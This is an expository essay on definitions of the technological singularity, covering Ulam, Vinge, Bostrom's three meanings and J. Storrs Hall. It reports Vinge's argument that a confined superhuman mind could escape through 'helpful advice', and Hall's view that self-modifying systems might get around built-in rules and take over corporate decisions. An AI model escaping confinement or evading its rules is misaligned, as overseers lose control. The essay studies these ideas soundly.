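# Definitions of the technological singularity: Vinge, Hall and the limits of prediction

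## What the word singularity borrows from mathematics and physics

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes earlier methods of prediction fail. Most versions focus on machines, though some writers allow for enhanced human brains or networks that join people and computers. Authors differ on which part of the definition is essential. Some mean the arrival of the superior intelligence itself, while others mean a period of extremely fast technical progress or the date after which forecasts become useless.

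Mathematicians and physicists used the word "singularity" first, and they mean different things by it. Writers on technology borrowed several ideas along with the word, and those ideas are less consistent with one another than a reader might expect from the shared name.

### Growth without bound

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving smoothly. The most relevant example for technology is 1/(T − t), where t is the time and T is a fixed date. The function has a finite value at any time before T, but it grows without bound as t approaches T. At T the denominator is zero, so the function has no value. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

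An exponential curve has no such point, although people often describe very fast growth as exponential. It grows in proportion to its present size, so it doubles at equal intervals for ever, and its value is finite at every date. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 1 percent a year. One grows exponentially. The other follows 100/(100 − t), which is the curve above multiplied by 100, with T at year 100.

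| Year | Exponential | 100/(100 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 99.9 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2.72 | no value |
| 200 | 7.39 | −1 |

The exponential doubles about every 69 years. The other quantity doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 100. After that date the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or an economy.

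What separates the two curves is how strongly growth feeds on itself. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a general equation for the growth of knowledge:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the rate at which it increases, g is a constant, and the exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. X grows exponentially when φ = 1 and follows the right-hand column of the table when φ = 2. For any φ above 1, X becomes infinite at a definite date. If X starts at 1 and grows at first by 1 percent a year, that date is year 100/(φ − 1), so lowering φ from 2 to 1.1 delays the singularity from year 100 to year 1,000.

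Curves of this kind have fitted real data for long periods. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted one to world population growth in a *Science* paper titled "Doomsday: Friday 13 November, A.D. 2026". The population stopped following the curve in the 1970s, decades before 2026.

One should expect a failure like this. Sandberg quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who describe singularities as "always mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" that mark an approaching change of regime. If a model with a finite-time singularity fits the data well, something in the process will probably change before T, but the formula doesn't show what. Sandberg also complains that the name has led people to dismiss the technological singularity as unphysical because they assume it must involve a real infinity. He finds that few if any of its proponents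 think infinite progress is plausible.

### Broken laws and hidden regions

In physics the word belongs to general relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity, where a singularity is a breakdown in the structure of spacetime. It is not an object at the middle of a black hole because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) points out, a location presupposes a well-behaved geometry, and the geometry has failed. The most widely accepted criterion is therefore based on paths. Roughly, a spacetime is singular if it contains a path that ends after a finite time, as measured by a traveller following it, and cannot be continued. The strength of the gravitational field may increase without bound along such a path, as a function can at a mathematical singularity, but the criterion does not require this.

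Physicists disagree about what the singularities predicted by general relativity mean. Many take them as a sign that the theory breaks down and can no longer be trusted there. Others hope they are real phenomena, radically unlike anything yet observed.

A black hole is a region that nothing, including light, can leave, and it typically contains a singularity. Its boundary is called the event horizon. An observer outside can drop a probe through the horizon but will never receive a signal that the probe sends from inside. The horizon is separate from the singularity. At the horizon of a large black hole, the known laws of physics work as usual, and a traveller falling through would notice nothing in particular. General relativity cannot predict how spacetime develops near a singularity, but a horizon keeps that failure from affecting predictions about the outside. Physicists have also studied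 singularities without horizons, called naked singularities, which worry theorists because the failure could then affect predictions about the rest of the universe.

A writer who calls a future event a singularity may mean a quantity that grows to infinity, a point where the accepted laws stop working, or a boundary that blocks the view. None of these requires the others. The curve 1/(T − t) grows to infinity as t approaches T, but anyone who knows the formula can calculate its value at any time before T. A horizon blocks the view without any quantity growing, and the accepted laws still hold there.

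Popular accounts switch between images of the singularity. Brand's 1999 book chapter *The Singularity* begins with a collapsing star and quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and the ability to predict would both fail at the singularity. It later places the future beyond an "imagined event horizon", which is a different part of a black hole from the singularity. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry starts with a graph that veers off towards infinity, then describes technology accelerating "off the map" into regions nobody can predict.

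Which objections matter depends on whether the singularity means infinite growth or a limit on prediction. Good evidence that technical growth will level off would refute a claim about infinite growth, but it would do little to weaken a claim about the limits of prediction. A slow transition to minds that no human could follow might make forecasting just as hard as a fast one would.

### Ulam's recollection of von Neumann

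The word entered discussions of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who did founding work in game theory and electronic computing and died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life that came with it. Both seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

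Ulam recalls the conversation in one sentence, without dating it or making clear who used the word. The sentence was already in the draft he sent at the end of 1957 to Robert Oppenheimer, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In their letters, Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) discuss the draft as a whole. Ulam apologised for writing it in haste to meet a deadline, and Oppenheimer answered that he would not change a word. The evidence supports only the claim that Ulam chose or remembered the term when he summed up a conversation with von Neumann, although later authors often credit von Neumann with it.

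Ulam's sentence concerns accelerating progress and does not mention machine intelligence. Elsewhere in the obituary he describes von Neumann's work on computers and his unfinished theory of automata, but he does not connect either to accelerating progress. He also does not call the future unpredictable. The claim that human affairs "as we know them" could not go on is about how much would change, and a person could hold it while having a fairly clear idea of what would come next.

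"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. The function 1/(T − t) has a milder kind of singularity, called a pole, where its value grows toward infinity as t approaches T. Near an essential singularity, a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. For example, sin(1/(T − t)) swings between −1 and 1 faster and faster as t nears T. If Ulam meant the term strictly, he was picturing a history that grows erratic, which does not imply infinite progress. He may have meant "essential" in the everyday sense.

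A small hint suggests that Ulam had the mathematics in mind. On the next page he writes that von Neumann's great knowledge of history shaped his view of coming events by "a sort of analytic continuation". This technique extends a function beyond the region where its values are known, and it can fail at singularities. Ulam adds that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were correct, but that he wrongly feared another calamity almost immediately afterwards.

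### Vinge and Hall

Vernor Vinge, who died in 2024, did more than anyone else to attach the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. He was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University, a computer scientist and a science fiction novelist. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* won a Hugo Award, according to the introductory note to *What is the Singularity?*, a reprint of his best-known essay. He wrote the essay for a NASA symposium in March 1993. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) said that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would cause a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth.

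J. Storrs Hall is a computer scientist who received his doctorate from Rutgers University in 1994. He became known for his ideas in nanotechnology, especially "utility fog", a proposed material made of swarming microscopic robots. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists papers on self-improving AI from 2006, the book *Beyond AI* (2007) and a term as president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, in 2009 and 2010. His paper on utility fog appeared in the same NASA volume as Vinge's essay.

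### Bostrom's three meanings

By the late 1990s the word had so many meanings that people were misunderstanding one another in arguments about it. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized a critical discussion of Vinge's idea. He reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week public debate followed in September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

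One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose comment More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprint. Bostrom observed that different authors meant different things by "the singularity", and that sometimes a single author did so on different occasions. He separated three meanings:

- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Verticality: a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
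- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom gives "prediction horizon" as another name for it.

The word superintelligence now usually refers to the mind itself, meaning an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field.

Some items on the list match the older senses of the word more closely than others. Verticality is a weaker form of the finite-time singularity. The name suggests a curve that goes straight up, but the definition requires only extreme speed, so a fast enough exponential would meet it. Unpredictability covers both the broken laws and the blocked view without distinguishing them. Superintelligence, which Vinge named as the cause, has no counterpart in mathematics or in the physics of black holes, so the borrowed word is least informative about it. The idea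 came into the discussion from computing, where I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. One is the inflexion point, when accelerating growth begins to slow, which is nearly the reverse of a curve that runs to infinity. But he too finds that the main meanings fall into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He credits this grouping to Bostrom.

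Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three claims and wanted to know which of them belonged to the definition. If superintelligence arrives and technology advances rapidly, but people forecast the results well, then either no singularity has occurred, or one has and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this question purely verbal but worth settling. A message headed *Singularity* quotes Vinge's reply on speed, that verticality is "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence".

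## Vernor Vinge's definition

Vinge described the technological singularity at least half a dozen times between 1983 and 2010, in a magazine column, a conference paper, interviews, replies to critics and notes for talks. The versions differ enough that a critic can refute one without refuting another.

### The centre of a black hole

By his own account, Vinge first used the term on a scientific panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes his recollection, from a 2001 interview, in its entry *Singularity*. He had reasoned that if people ever produced a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be different, and would be "in some sense unknowable" because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

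Vinge put the idea into print in January 1983, in a 900-word column for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", and human beings would no longer understand the world. He called this change "impenetrable" and compared it to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

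In this sentence, Vinge draws the comparison with the singularity itself, loosely pictured as a knot in the middle of the black hole, and does not mention the event horizon. The comparison suits a claim that the known rules fail, but the word "impenetrable" would better suit the horizon, which blocks the view from outside.

Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had already run into the problem. He wrote that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. By this reasoning, a writer can describe even a remote century as long as nobody has built a superhuman mind by then.

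Vinge returned to the subject in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage that GreaterWrong's *Vinge law* reproduces. One of his early stories, "Bookworm, Run!", concerns a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to receive the same treatment. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge then repeated the sentence from *Omni* almost word for word, but left out the black hole and called a singularity "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He added that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television, but a dog never could.

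The new wording makes a weaker claim than calling the singularity impenetrable, because a person whose extrapolations fail may still find a better model. Vinge doesn't seem to have noticed the difference, since the same sentence ends with the world passing "beyond our understanding".

### Four routes to a superhuman mind

The fullest version is the NASA paper. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the original text of that paper, starts from the cause, which is the creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence. He lists four ways to get there:

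- Developers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge called the network and interface routes "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely easier than pure artificial intelligence, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also counted the variety of routes as a reason to expect the singularity. Because some of these routes amplify human intelligence, the superior mind in his definition need not be a machine.

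Vinge spent only one sentence on how the machine route would go beyond human level, writing that if people can build a human-equivalent machine, there is little doubt that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He supported this by quoting I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines. The philosopher Max More objected to this step in the 1998 discussion because he found human-level AI fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote. Vinge answered that most people he talked to had the opposite difficulty and could not believe in the human-level machine. That may be true, but it doesn't address More's doubt.

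### From faster simulation to discarded models

Vinge expected such minds to speed up progress, and he argued for this by analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try every variation out on living creatures. In his phrase, "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can imagine what would happen if they did this or that and reject most options without trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge argued that people were now creating the means to run such simulations much faster still, which would lead to a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Part of the progress would be the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale.

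This argument supports a claim about speed better than one about understanding. An engineer whose simulations finish a thousand times sooner gets more answers and can often make sense of them. To conclude that human understanding will fail, Vinge relies on the size of the gap between humans and other animals, and assumes that the gap between superhuman intelligence and humans will be of the same kind.

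Vinge describes the change, from the human point of view, as throwing away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He also calls it "an exponential runaway", although an exponential curve is finite at every date. In the central sentence of the definition, he calls the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In a slightly revised text of the essay, he wrote "our old models". The extra word brings the sentence closer to the 1987 version, in which people need new models and may be able to find them.

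Vinge then distinguishes his idea from the remark Ulam had attributed to von Neumann, which Vinge took to be about ordinary technical progress. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he writes. Without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". On this view, human minds limit what people can do with their inventions, so more inventions alone would not produce a new era.

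A few pages later, he instead calls runaway the essence. In a future without a singularity, he says, there would never be "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". The two statements conflict in at least one case. People might build one mind far better than their own, but for some reason neither they nor it could build a better one. There would then be superhumanity without a runaway, and the 1993 paper does not settle whether that would be a singularity. In 1998 Vinge treated extreme speed as a side effect of superintelligence, which fits the first statement better.

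### The opaque wall

Vinge drew his evidence that prediction was already failing from his own field, science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science, attempt specific stories about everything technology might do. In 1993 he reported that more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place superhuman minds millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to a post-human age, and by 1993 even interplanetary ones did. The limit had moved closer since the *Omni* column, in which interstellar futures were out of reach.

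Campbell's rejection letter is at best suggestive evidence about prediction, because a novelist, unlike a forecaster, needs characters whose motives readers can follow. The letter shows that nobody could write a convincing superhuman hero, but not that nobody could foresee, for instance, whether superhuman minds would use more energy than humans do.

Writers also found ways around the difficulty of depicting superhuman intelligence. In 1987 Vinge advised keeping supermen offstage, or showing them as children or in disguise. His later novels take place in a galaxy where physical law limits intelligence more tightly toward the centre, so that people of human ability can have adventures there. Vinge (2005) said in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* that about half of modern interstellar adventure had post-human or transhuman players somewhere in the background, and that many authors mentioned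 them mainly to explain why they stayed out of sight.

In the 1993 paper, Vinge says little about the time after the event. He asks what happens "a month or two (or a day or two) after that" and answers that he has only analogies, above all the rise of humankind.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

The paper's best-known distinction comes from an argument about safety. Eric Drexler, who made nanotechnology famous, had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner at home, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's planning would take about five minutes of the masters' time.

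Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a humanlike mind that runs much faster than a human one. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks would amount to more than 57,000 years of experience.

Strong superhumanity means a mind that is better than human in kind as well as in speed. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what such a mind would be like, so he used the example of a dog's mind running enormously faster than normal. He asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce any human insight, and he expected the reader to say no. The faster dog would have the same thoughts sooner, but it would never produce a proof in geometry.

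The NASA text includes an aside here that the revised version omits. Vinge says that if somebody "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed, "we might see something different". This matters because a fast mind that can redesign itself might improve in ways other than speed.

Mind uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, shows how the two kinds can look alike from outside. In the mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge said that the most conservative form of uploading would give only weak superhumanity. The uploaded people would not become much greater within themselves, but to the outside world "a form of superhumanity would exist".

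Vinge believed that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. He thought strongly superhuman entities would probably communicate at widely varying rates, some far above those of speech or writing. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. He concluded that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them. These guesses suggest that Vinge did not consider the future beyond the singularity completely impossible to reason about.

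### The forecast

In 1993, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying the same for the previous thirty. To keep his own deadline from shifting as time passed, Vinge gave a range of years, which ends four years from now: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which three of his four routes depend on. He thought it was probably foolish to expect a human-equivalent machine before hardware was as powerful as a brain. Developing the software would take false starts and experiments, so he thought the machine would most likely arrive only when hardware was well past that level.

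The weak point in Vinge's forecast was the estimate of the brain's computing power. According to Vinge, participants at a workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines in August 1992 disagreed about it by many orders of magnitude. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain, which gives a range of 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's own. One minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If performance doubles every two years, the first gap takes about 20 years to close and the second about 66.

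Vinge later gave inconsistent dates for the singularity. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with the journalist Kelly (1995), he said that it would happen within 50 years if his ideas were right, which extends the limit to 2045. In notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) reaffirmed his earlier window of 2005 to 2030.

In the interview with Kelly, Vinge also called his vision "very narrow" compared with other apocalyptic ideas then in circulation. He said that machines as smart as humans would soon lead to machines smarter than any human, which would end the human era. He then explained the name by saying that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", which is his most extreme statement about what can be known after the singularity.

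### Two claims

Three years later, answering the commentators whom Hanson had brought together, Vinge reduced the idea to two claims:

1. If technical progress continues for a few more years, people will plausibly be able to create superhuman intelligence.
2. Once such intelligence existed, progress would take forms "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Both claims are conditional. The first is about what people could build if progress continued, and the second is about what would follow if they built it. Someone who thinks superhuman intelligence is centuries away, or impossible, could still accept the second. Neither claim includes a runaway or a sudden transition, and "less understandable" allows for partial understanding.

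Vinge also agreed with the physicist Gregory Benford that his kind of singularity did not imply that anything becomes infinite, and he told another commentator, Peter McCluskey, that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the name. He had wanted the word to convey a "wall" or "prediction horizon", by metaphor with general relativity. He described this as a place where "a smooth simple model fails and some more complicated description is necessary". On that reading, what lies beyond the horizon can still be described, though with more difficulty.

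The commentators challenged Vinge most on unknowability. He was used to people who doubted that machines could think at all, and was struck that this group mostly accepted that they could but disputed his claim that nobody could know what superhumans would be like. In response, he distinguished a mild form of the claim from a strong one. The mild form, which he considered "still very credible", holds that progress and technology in a superhuman world would be different in quality from those of the past and less knowable. His intuition also favoured the strong form, in which superhumans themselves are unknowable, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way.

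Vinge added that over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. In this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human being. It would base its decisions on what came up from an enormous unconscious organisation, much as people rely on hunches whose origin they cannot trace. Such a creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, a situation Vinge called "fairly imaginable".

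In the mailing-list debate, Vinge repeated the two claims and added that they left the form of the post-human environment "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson found this too vague to analyse. For planning, Vinge distinguished three futures. The singularity might not happen or might not be recognisable, it might come as a hard takeoff (a very fast passage to superhuman intelligence), or it might come as a soft takeoff (a gradual one). He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff arising from vast numbers of small networked processors. He ranked the failure of the whole project for lack of good software second. Intelligence amplification and the gentle growth of humans and their machines into a kind of superorganism tied for third.

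### Opera and the flatworm

Vinge (2007) gave his last major restatement of the definition in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation on 15 February 2007. He thought it plausible that technology would soon let people "create (or become)" beings superior to humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". He called this event the technological singularity and said that what lies beyond it is "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

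This version is stricter than the earlier ones in one respect, because it requires surpassing humans in every dimension. A machine that beat every human at science and engineering but wrote poor music would not qualify, though it would have greater-than-human intelligence in an ordinary sense. The words "or become" also allow for humans reaching this level themselves.

With the flatworm comparison, Vinge also returned to much of the stronger claim he had retreated from in 1998. A flatworm cannot form even a crude idea of opera, whereas people could imagine the person with superb intuition fairly well. Vinge remarked that the comparison makes long-term thinking impractical in a singularity future "almost by definition". This suited his talk, which was about the futures in which long-term planning would still be worthwhile. He gave no new argument for the stronger claim.

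### Signs that no singularity is coming

Vinge regularly asked what people would observe if he was wrong. In 1993 he considered the possibility that the brain was far more powerful than most people thought, or that Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds were sound. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing new hardware. Machines would be impressive, but none would ever wake up. People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Gunther Stent had predicted something similar in 1969, though Vinge noted that Stent himself said transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his prediction.

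By 1998 he thought that the likeliest obstacle was software. He expressed it in a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", after the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It puts the maximum effectiveness of a software system in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware:

S = k log H

Here S stands for software, H for hardware and k for a constant. If H doubles every two years, S increases by the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in what computers can do. A thousandfold improvement in hardware raises S by about ten of these increments. Vinge said he was not claiming the principle was true, and that it was not even properly stated without a measure of software effectiveness.

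He drew a test from it. If programming remained a branch of engineering, with deterministic methods and a history of large failed projects, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If builders of very powerful systems turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, the singularity was probably coming. In his April 2005 talk, he added neural networks and programming "as an exercise in training/teaching" to the second group. Developers now produce the leading AI systems by training large neural networks, so by this test events have gone the way he associated with a singularity. He also looked for lasting technological unemployment, as distinct from jobs moving between sectors, as a sign.

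In his 2007 talk, Vinge describes the failure in stages, in a scenario he calls the "Age of Failed Dreams". Large software projects fail so badly that their sponsors have to abandon them. Demand for better hardware then falls because nobody can make proper use of it, and manufacturers slow their improvement schedules. Moore's Law fails even though no physical barrier is evidently near. Materials science research then stagnates for lack of new computers. Simple and regular devices such as data storage are the last to stop improving. In 2040, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where the singularity is.

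For the longer run he sketched three paths: a return to the threat of nuclear war, a peaceful golden age with a high standard of living everywhere, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the golden age. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

### What stays fixed

| Year | The cause | What people can know afterwards | When |
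|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | intelligences greater than human | the world is far beyond their understanding | soon |
| 1993 | entities with greater than human intelligence | present models must be discarded | 2005 to 2030 |
| 1995 | machines smarter than any human | nothing | within 50 years |
| 1998 | superhuman intelligence | less than about past advances | after a few more years of progress |
| 2007 | creatures superior in every intellectual and creative dimension | as much as a flatworm knows of opera | fairly near future |
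| 2010 | the same as in 2007 | no more than in 1993 | 2005 to 2030 |

The cause of the singularity hardly changes across Vinge's accounts, although he revised the routes to it. Every account also includes some loss of understanding, but the extent varies. The claims of total loss, from 1995 and 2007, come from an interview and the opening of a talk. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the term "singularity" more moderately than he had to Kelly. He said that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and that by analogy with physics, what lies beyond the technological one is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

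Vinge usually predicted a fast transition, but his definition never required one. In the same talk, he allowed for a hard takeoff in perhaps less than 100 hours and a soft one lasting years, with people possibly unable to agree on when it began or ended. He called both of them transitions through the singularity. His dates are also forecasts, so if 2030 passes without a superhuman mind, he will have been wrong about the timing, but this won't affect the definition.

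Bostrom asks what we should say if superintelligence arrives and people forecast its effects well. Vinge's texts support two answers. In 1987 he described the singularity as the place where extrapolation fails, so if extrapolation still worked, there would have been no singularity. In 2007 he described it as the arrival of superior creatures, and made a separate claim that what comes after is unimaginable. By that definition, the singularity would have happened and Vinge would have been wrong about its consequences.

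## J. Storrs Hall's definition

Hall published his definition in the March–April 2006 issue of *The Futurist*, a magazine of the World Future Society. The main article, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, drew on his book *The Singularity Is Near* and appeared with comments from several other writers. Tucker (2006) introduced the debate in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*. Hall's comment, *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), is shorter than a page, and the definition is one sentence near the end.

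Hall grants that the singularity may mean different things to different people. He defines it as the point at which "intelligences significantly greater than our own" have taken charge of "so many" of the processes essential to people's lives that "mere humans" are no longer able to predict "what happens next".

Kurzweil had defined the singularity as a period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that it would irreversibly alter human existence. Hall's definition includes neither speed nor irreversibility. It also sets a condition on what superior minds do, whereas Vinge's 2007 definition requires only that they exist.

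### Intelligence, control, share and prediction

In Hall's definition, greater intelligences control a large share of the processes people depend on, and as a result unaided humans can no longer predict events.

Hall asks for "significantly greater" intelligence without saying how much greater. A year later he offered a scale in "Kinds of Minds", a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*. He uses "epihuman" for an AI just above the range of individual humans. As a model, he suggests taking the ten smartest people you know, removing their egos and copying each of them a hundred times, so that a thousand people work on one project. Such a machine could stand in for a fairly large company, but no single one could "rock the boat to a great degree". A "hyperhuman" AI would equal a thousand epihuman ones, tightly integrated, and would be about as productive as the whole human race. The words "our own"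 in the 2006 definition could refer to one person's intelligence, in which case epihuman machines may qualify, or to humanity's, in which case only hyperhuman machines do.

Hall doesn't define control, which could mean making the final decision or giving advice that nobody dares to reject. He doesn't require the machines to have seized control or to want it. The condition would add little for a hyperhuman AI, because Hall expects such a machine to do much as it likes, except where it has to deal with other AIs. An epihuman machine has less power of its own, so it matters much more which processes people hand over to it.

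Hall's definition gives no number for the share of processes. "So many" means as many as it takes for prediction to fail, so nobody can use the definition to work out in advance when that will happen. The definition does exclude failures of prediction that have other causes. An earthquake or a stupid machine can upset everyone's plans without any superior mind being involved. Hall also worried about AI below the human level, because people might put it in charge of things that neither they nor the machine understood. The results could be very hard to predict, but they would not be a singularity in his sense.

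The phrase "mere humans" leaves open the possibility that the machines themselves, or people with their help, could predict events well. People can also understand developments they failed to predict. Hall points out that ten years earlier the average scientist could not have foreseen that most mobile phones would have cameras and colour screens, but that people "can follow, if not predict", by understanding such things at a very high level of abstraction. He believed that humans could understand any specific thing a hyperhuman AI did, but would find the total volume of its work increasingly hard to follow.

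John Smart of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, another contributor to the debate that Tucker introduced, called the idea that the future can't be predicted "demonstrably false" for many trends in computing, though he added that nobody yet knew how people would use those technologies. Hall's definition can accommodate Smart's objection if "what happens next" refers to particular events. A person may know that computers will be a thousand times more powerful in ten years but not know whether the bank will renew a loan next month.

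### Why control matters to Hall

Kurzweil expected people to pattern machine intelligence on the human brain, so that the machines would have human values built in. In The Futurist, Hall agreed that this would be wise but thought it all too likely that somebody would find a shortcut. Corporations already used large data-mining and decision-support systems whose algorithms "no human manager understands". He thought it was a very short step from these to a system that made better decisions than the managers, at least for profits.

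Hall does not explain how such a system would get from giving advice to having control, but it is easy to see how this could happen without a struggle. A manager who overrules a system that is usually right will usually lose money by it. A company that notices this will discourage managers from overruling the system, and after a while their approval becomes a formality, which leaves the system in control.

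Hall (2006) explained the economics behind this view in an article published the same month, *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* He estimated that a human-equivalent machine would need between 10 and 10,000 teraops (a teraop is a trillion operations per second). He projected that a thousand dollars would not buy 10 teraops until after 2010, but he expected a corporation to pay at least a million dollars for a good decision-maker. On his curve, a million dollars would buy roughly 60 teraops in 2006, already within the range. He concluded that only the programming was missing and that strong AI would probably appear first in corporate management, and next in the military.

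Hall thought corporations would probably program such machines to compete first and consider ethics, the economy or the environment later, if at all. He added that managers' legal duty to shareholders arguably required this. Built-in rules might not help, because a learning system necessarily modifies itself and would have a good chance of getting around them, as people and corporations already do with laws.

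Hall was right that developers would build powerful learning systems without first scanning a human brain neuron by neuron. His guess that these systems would be used first in corporate management is harder to defend, because they came into use in many kinds of work at about the same time.

Hall also questions in the article what it means for humans to be in control. Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had written that if machines came to do everything better than people, either the machines would make all their own decisions or humans would keep control of them. Hall calls this a false choice. His example is a huge machine that people have already built, the United States government and legal system. He argues that complex computer programs are sets of rules and that sets of rules are programs, so the government is "a giant computer program—with guns". It is made up of people,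 but its rules are meant to make those people act differently from how they otherwise would.

American voters together have a strong hold over this machine, but no individual voter has significant power. Hall considers this human control in a distributed sense, because "millions of nerves of pain and pleasure" run into the system from the people it governs. He thinks it is much safer than control by one person or a small group. He says, without giving a source for the figure, that governments killed more than 200 million people in the twentieth century, and that the vast majority died under that kind of rule. He therefore sees no need to tie every AI to the will of the people, provided that systems with such ties supervise the others.

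The analogy gives good support to the claim that control comes in degrees. It is less useful for understanding how to govern superior minds, because officials and judges are no more intelligent than the voters they answer to and work at the same speed. The example of government also shows that people can lose control of a process and still be able to predict it. No individual taxpayer controls the tax office, but most can predict when their taxes are due, because the rules are public and human officials apply them in familiar ways. For prediction to fail as Hall describes, the systems in control must also act for reasons that people cannot anticipate.

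### A sealed genius and several hundred specialists

Suppose engineers build a machine better than any human at every intellectual task and keep it in a sealed laboratory, where it controls nothing and nobody acts on its output. No one can predict what it will think of next, but the banks and power stations outside run as before, and people can predict them as well as they ever could. A singularity has occurred by Vinge's 2007 definition, because the superior creature exists, but not by Hall's.

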